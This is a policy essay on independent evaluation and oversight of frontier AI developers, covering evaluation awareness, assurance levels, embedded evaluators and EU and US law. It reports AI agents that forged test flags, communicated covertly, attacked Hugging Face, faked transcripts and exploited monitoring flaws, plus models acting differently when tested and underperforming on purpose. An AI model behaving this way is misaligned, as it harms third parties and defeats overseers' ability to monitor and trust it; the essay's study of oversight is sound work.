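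Evidence from 2026 suggests that s is above zero for leading models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) collects findings from developers' system cards, which report that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested. Models don't always put this into words. Anthropic examined the internal activations of Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness.

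If the model recognised 6.5% of tests, the bound would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.107%. But the formula assumes that whether the model recognises a test is unrelated to how it would otherwise have behaved. A model might recognise mainly the tests that tempt it to misbehave. The most important results would then be worthless, and the low overall recognition rate would hide this.

Awareness of being tested also seems to affect behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, an older model. When they removed thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning may alter more than its belief about being tested, but both results suggest that this belief reduces covert actions. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding internal signals in Opus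 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness always affects black-box results. The published figures don't establish a claim that strong, but it is still a sensible working rule for tests of deception, because evaluators who see only outputs cannot estimate s. Tests of ability are also vulnerable. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, says there is growing evidence of models deliberately doing badly.

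Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to receive the model's raw reasoning, its activations, fine-tuning access and versions with fewer safeguards. It also proposes giving them whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary. The second proposal is attractive because nobody has to predict which tools will matter. Even with deeper access, a detector meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested could fail on unfamiliar cases, as the lie detectors did in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

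### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels cover the whole company as well as its models, because a correct conclusion about one system can fail to hold for the company. A developer may have a well-guarded public model and a much riskier internal one, or may change a tool or filter after the audit.

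| Level | Time | What the auditor examines | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an interface, including versions without filters; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take great skill to draw out |
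| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, chip records, decision records, staff in several departments | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the samples |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models in full, training data, any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chips; collusion |
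| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to evade it | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

For the sample promise, an AAL-1 audit could look for the named capability in the version the developer supplied. An AAL-2 audit could check the records to see whether the developer halted the run it had reported. Ruling out a second, secret run would take AAL-3, at least if the run was large.

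Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million a year for the top two. Those sums are small for companies of this size, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In January 2026, only AAL-1 was in use. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought the top two levels might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from more auditing, but their table states plainly what each level cannot detect.

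The terms are not yet standard. Charnock and colleagues define their own three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what evaluators receive rather than how confident they can be. They count the raw scores behind a model's word choices as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include them in AAL-1, which they describe as black-box. A developer that reports "black-box testing" therefore needs to list what the testers could do.

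### Access and evidence

Companies have begun to promise outsiders more access, and such promises can blur the distinction in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Access is permission to examine something, whereas a result is evidence only if it bears on a particular claim. More access does not make an unsuitable test relevant to that claim.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating evaluations like any other scientific experiment and asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. People often claim more than the measurements support. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows that people use scores on GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over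 AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test.

A good test can also be irrelevant because of when it is run. According to Apollo Research, tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Even full access to a finished model's weights would give an evaluator no evidence about a different model still in training. But an evaluator with only a query interface could trigger the sample promise by getting a half-trained model to guide a novice through building the named weapon.

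## Evaluators working inside the companies

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from outside the company in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it access through an interface to the finished model and a version without guardrails, let it read the model's raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before it was published on 26 June. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI started the tests in which agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face.

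METR could hardly have predicted the attack from the information it had. The attack depended partly on the unreleased model, on test tasks that happened to be impossible, and on shared software that let supposedly isolated agents leave messages for each other. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access to its systems and staff, might have noticed these things, although OpenAI's own employees did not notice them in time.

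### Why work from the inside

Some risks arise during training and may not be visible in the finished model. A post in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* argues that testing the final version will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate. The post proposes training-run assessments, in which outsiders examine versions saved during training, the tasks the model practised on, the rewards it received, and how staff responded to warning signs. If a model had been rewarded for secretly editing the tests it was supposed to pass, it might behave well in front of an evaluator, but the training records would show what had been rewarded.

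Other risks depend on the company's own systems. METR reports that in March 2026 one of its staff members spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their security limits and act with all of their users' permissions.

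No test of a model would have revealed these flaws, because they were in the software around it. The researchers needed internal code, documentation and conversations with technical staff to find them. OpenAI told the researchers it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

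Outsiders working inside a developer faced their first hard case in the weeks after the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how OpenAI let them examine the evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was on contract with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

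OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It invited the team back to clarify how staff had compiled the data, and again to provide a fuller set of transcripts after the team pointed out gaps. By the end, the team had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

They worked out that the trouble began with ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could communicate by creating folders in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually communicated this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

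Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate valid flags without completing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

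The evidence was harder to read than to get. Three investigators had six days to go through 1,300 extremely long transcripts, or about 72 per person per day. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers and worse at judgment. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

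The transcripts were also open to doubt because the agents had researched how to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained faked command records, all on a small scale as far as the investigators could tell. Even an evaluator with access to all of a company's logs may still have to check whether the model under investigation altered them.

OpenAI decided which questions Wijk and colleagues could ask. It limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The team's 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The team had not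 seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says the team's assessment informed its own analysis.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the work. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

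Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and asked that investigators get the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

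The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review these investigations and be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

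### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that the company is developing:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
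- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly.
- The highest tier adds access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator there so far.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, on evaluations and adversarial testing. It was also in talks with Hugging Face.

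OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the announcement. Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help debug them.

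| Evaluator | Staff and duration | Systems open to them | Contact with employees | Control of scope | Publication and redaction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; length unclear | Roughly those of Anthropic's risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Broad: risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | None under METR's standard policy |
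| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | More limited than METR's | Unclear | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Selected models and saved versions, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved if others make contact | Four agreed claims; OpenAI can withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Unclear |
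| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Unclear | METR sets priorities within that run | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | None under METR's standard policy |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; raw reasoning; selected tests; transcripts; safety cases | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI's own alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
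| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Will publish some findings as the work progresses | Unclear |

METR's standard policy lets it accept free use of the models, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation.

Google, Meta and xAI promised outside assessment when they signed the White House Accord. In September, the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI were among those who publicly called for embedding evaluators inside the companies. Neither the promise nor the call commits the companies to a particular evaluator or level of access.

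### The terms against the minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter asks that evaluators be independent and keep editorial control, and that companies bring in several organisations with different expertise. It calls for the terms and findings to be public, with short-lived redactions for a few narrow purposes. It also asks that evaluators be protected from retaliation and have the same access as highly privileged employees.

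METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the letter's terms on access and publication. But the letter exempts only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties from access, while Anthropic also withholds model architecture and legally privileged material. Architecture could matter to a risk assessment. For example, if a model's architecture let it do much of its reasoning without producing readable text, monitoring that text would be less useful.

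OpenAI does better on variety, since it chose four organisations with different specialities, while Anthropic has given the highest level of access to only one. But OpenAI's terms are weaker in most other respects. Apollo's dealings with staff fall short of the "candid and direct one-on-one communication" in the letter. METR can choose what to investigate only within a single training run. Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment, but says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

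Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which may be the most serious restriction in its terms, since one of the main reasons for embedding is that outsiders can't otherwise see such models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This largely satisfies the request in the letter for unfiltered communication with a company's board. But the public report will cover only released models, so readers can't infer from a reassuring report that the internal model behaved well.

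Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call an independent assessor, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The letter would exclude an evaluator with significant other business with the company. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that is different from telling the public whether they are safe.

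The announced terms do less to protect evaluators from retaliation than to meet any of the other conditions. Transluce's summary mentions neither legal protection nor guaranteed funding. It does describe an appeals process. A dispute about access or redactions goes to OpenAI's contact person, then to OpenAI's executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly.

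The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluation. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under, and the letter lists METR's Frontier Risk Report and SecureBio among its early adopters. This will make the arrangements easier to compare. A report can follow the standard by disclosing that the evaluator had poor access, so readers will still need to look at the disclosed terms.

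Apollo Research's principles set a higher standard for evaluators' access than its agreement with OpenAI does. Apollo thinks developers should have to justify giving outsiders less access than their own testers get. At OpenAI, the burden is on the outsiders, at least in the case of Transluce, which must request anything beyond the initial list. Apollo also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. Limiting who sees that information protects developers' secrets and makes it harder for them to argue that wider access would necessarily be reckless.

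### "Employee-like access"

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Many researchers thought the November terms fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. Evaluators who rely on documents alone won't find a problem that nobody has written down.

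Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. He had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, so he knew how such work is done, though a dismissed employee also has reasons to be critical. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. It also notes that OpenAI described METR's work as less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions, including access to training code.

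OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were receiving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Much of this is compatible with the criticism. Assessors can have unusually deep access to a few systems and still have nothing like an employee's access, and Transluce's description of its terms confirms that this was true for at least one of them. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse, because Anthropic had agreed to considerably broader terms with METR a month earlier. OpenAI has a better argument for limiting the scope of a first project. A team that spends four months on four precise claims may learn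 more than one that looks through the whole company without a specific focus, provided it can follow the evidence beyond those claims.

Developers also worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. This is plausible, since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. During the summer exercise on monitoring, OpenAI had the researchers accompanied and gave them devices that stayed in the building. Such precautions limit what evaluators can take away without restricting what they can see, so they are better than confining evaluators to a short list of approved documents.

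### Attestation and redaction

Even when an evaluator learns something important, the public may not. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a special rule for information from employees, which works roughly like this:

1. An employee tells an Apollo assessor something relevant, such as that monitoring did not cover part of the company's internal use of a model.
2. The assessor looks for independent evidence, for instance in the monitoring records. If the records establish the point, Apollo can publish it, subject to redaction.
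3. If they don't, Apollo asks OpenAI for a company attestation, a formal written confirmation of what the assessor learned informally.
4. If OpenAI confirms it, Apollo can publish the information.
5. If OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot publish it, but may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This procedure helps because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, while a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. A regulator or court could hold a false statement against OpenAI more easily than a casual remark by an engineer. But the procedure also lets the company veto testimony that nobody can confirm from documents, and the most awkward facts may never have been written down.

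A refusal is informative only if the company usually confirms harmless facts. Suppose Apollo requests 100 attestations, of which 30 concern facts that would embarrass OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses 18 of those and 14 of the 70 harmless ones, then 18 of its 32 refusals, or 56%, concern embarrassing facts. If cautious lawyers refuse half of the harmless requests, the figure falls to 18 out of 53, or 34%, barely higher than the 30% a reader would have assumed without seeing a refusal. A company could therefore make its refusals uninformative by refusing many harmless requests too.

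Readers could draw better conclusions if evaluators published the number of requests, their general subjects and the reasons for each refusal. Transluce has promised similar reporting on access, covering what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

Redactions raise a similar problem, and the terms vary widely. In the summer exercise on monitoring, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. If the summary mentions no problem, that is not evidence that the researchers found none. The Hugging Face investigators could at least state whether any important omission remained unexplained. METR's agreement with Anthropic goes further and lets METR publicly dispute a redaction, though not reveal the redacted information.

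The permitted reasons for removing material also vary in breadth. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. The categories in Anthropic's agreement are much narrower. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, information covered by attorney–client privilege, and details of model architecture.

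Some information is both a legitimate secret and relevant to risk. For example, the details of a new training method may be valuable to a rival and may also explain why a model learned to deceive. When a company leaves such information out of a published report, an evaluator who has read the full text can judge for readers whether the omissions matter. METR did this in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Readers then have to trust METR, which is easier if METR has no reason to please Anthropic.

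### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

METR and Transluce refuse payment from developers, which removes one obvious reason to please them. But they still depend on developers for access, which evaluators need to do their work and to attract staff and donors. Developers choose their evaluators and, unless a law requires embedding, can decline to invite them back.

Two of the current arrangements resemble probation. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after seeing its current review. Each evaluator will therefore write its report while hoping for better terms from the company it is assessing. They may resist the temptation to be lenient, but the footnote by Wijk and colleagues shows that even conscientious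 researchers take the relationship into account.

There is also evidence that evaluators can criticize a developer and keep their access. Earlier in 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey's small sample, broad questions and framing made it weak evidence about risk. Anthropic later gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator. One case can't show that developers will always tolerate criticism, particularly of a product they are about to sell, but it counts against the idea that they invite only evaluators who will flatter them.

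The results published by early December came from these reviews and short exercises, along with the Hugging Face investigation and SecureBio's pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. It is too early to judge the larger programmes, because Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI run into January 2027 and Apollo's four months probably last until March.

None of the announced terms gives the evaluators the power to stop anything. If METR found that a model in OpenAI's largest training run had the dangerous capability named in the sample promise, it could tell OpenAI's staff and later publish a redacted account, but OpenAI could continue training. Transluce is in a somewhat stronger position because its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay the release of a model. But that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and delaying a release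 does not necessarily stop employees from using the model.

### Bank examiners and auditors

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Their daily work is similar, since both sit inside the company and read its internal records. But bank examiners have legal powers. A bank cannot remove them for asking unwelcome questions, and their agency can order it to change its practices. Six METR employees are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell warns that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. METR does have the advantage of being able to publish its findings, whereas those of bank examiners are normally confidential.

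Bank supervision also shows that legal powers don't prevent capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failures before the financial crisis. He found a culture too deferential to banks, and one person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting work. METR and Apollo staff will spend months among developers' employees, many of whom share their interests and could one day be their colleagues.

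*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, examined American banks where federal and state examiners took turns doing inspections on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often, although both groups applied the same rules to the same banks. The study linked the difference to state regulators' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. It found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Banning job moves between evaluators and developers might therefore do less good than funding evaluators better and clearly separating them from the industry's commercial success.

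Examiners can also see a problem and fail to act. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found in its own review that supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank but had not forced it to fix its weaknesses quickly enough. Embedded evaluators could easily end up in the same position, with many accurate findings that they have no means of enforcing.

A company usually chooses its own financial auditor, just as an AI developer usually chooses its own evaluator. The company also pays the auditor. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partners on an audit to rotate, and created a public body to inspect audit firms. Rules like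 these are meant to prevent arrangements like Goodfire's, which combines assessment with technical help.

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict of interest comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

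AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator or an independent body could assign the evaluators. Copying the rest of the scheme would be harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke from a chimney, but few organisations can assess a frontier training run. One of them, METR, already works for both of the developers that have announced embedding. Inspectors in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, whereas a second team of AI evaluators could repeat a test or reread a sample of transcripts only if the developer had kept the model and its records and gave the team access.

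## Legal powers to demand information, inspect and stop

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies invited them. A law can require a developer to let overseers in and give them the power to act on what they find. The main frontier AI laws do much more to require access than to grant that power.

### What each law lets an overseer do

A law can require a developer to publish information, report incidents, hand over documents, let officials test its model or submit to an outside audit. It can also let an overseer order a halt or impose a fine. The table compares three laws on these points. The EU column includes the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The compute thresholds are measured in arithmetic operations per training run.

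| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Main threshold** | Strictest duties above 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
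| **Publication** | Summary of training data | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| **Incident reports** | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Documents** | The Commission can demand them (Article 91) | Confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | The same summaries, plus registration every two years |
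| **Official tests** | Yes (Article 92) | No | No |
| **Outside review** | The code requires outside evaluators in most cases | Developer discloses how far it used them | Developer discloses how far it used them |
| **Power to stop** | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market (Article 93) | None | None |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

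A short reporting deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI had to report it only if it met another part of the definition. The most likely part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Many escapes from a test environment would probably not meet this standard.

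None of the three laws requires a full audit of a company. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside review. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence if someone later sued it for injury or damage. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so the attorney general would have had to supervise the certifiers closely. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, without obliging any developer to hire an auditor.

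### Internal use, and the missing power to stop

SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly cover internal deployment. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also review these assessments before deploying a model or using one "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out, so a developer could argue that several hundred engineers using a model every day are still only experimenting.

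The quarterly reports are summaries, and neither law gives officials the underlying test data or a technical way to check the reports. If a developer reports that its internal model poses little risk, officials have to accept that or find other grounds to investigate.

Whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally depends on several definitions. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Under one of its recitals, a company that builds its model into an AI system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. The definition of putting into service includes supplying a system in the EU for the company's "own use". The Act therefore probably covers a model that staff in an EU office use for daily work, but it might not cover one that only staff in San Francisco use.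 It also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market or goes into service. No court has yet decided how these provisions fit together.

Just Security notes that neither New York's nor California's frontier law lets a regulator halt deployment or require substantive safeguards. The EU can remove a model from its market, but Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run. The Commission could perhaps argue that a halt is one of the "mitigation measures" it may request, though a developer training a model in the United States would surely contest that. If a developer broke the sample promise and kept training, New York or California might fine it for departing from its published framework, but neither state's law would let officials stop the run.

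### The European procedure

The EU has the most complete set of powers, and they fall to the European Commission, mainly through its AI Office. The procedure for a general-purpose model goes roughly like this:

1. The AI Office learns of a possible breach. It can act on its own monitoring, on a request from a national authority, on a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, or on an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
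2. Under Article 91, the Commission asks the developer for documents and information. It must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
3. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and require access through an interface or to the source code.
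4. The Commission can then request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds: steps to comply with the Act, steps to reduce a risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
5. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.
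6. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaches its duties, ignores a request, refuses access or supplies misleading information.

A "request" is in effect a demand, because a developer that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The fine for misleading answers is particularly useful against an opaque developer, because officials who cannot check an answer today may be able to check it later, when an employee or another incident contradicts it. The 3% cap still limits how far fines can deter a breach, as the earlier calculations showed.

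The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This protects developers from demands based on rumours, but officials must first arrange access, recruit experts and run tests while the developer continues its work. The text does not set this condition for withdrawing a model, although the Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary.

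### How far the Commission has gone

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on AI developers' willingness to give it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

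The AI Office used its new powers within a month of receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

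According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after it judged the documents they had volunteered about their summer incidents inadequate. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe.

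Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A developer can therefore answer a request for information honestly and still leave out an incident it hasn't detected. The Commission could ask how the company searches its logs, which would at least show how far to trust its count of incidents.

It is also unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, and one of the two models involved was the unreleased research model. The case for EU authority is probably stronger for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the code requires signatories to manage a model's risks throughout its life once the Act covers it. A developer could still argue that a separate experiment outside Europe falls under the exclusion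 for research and testing.

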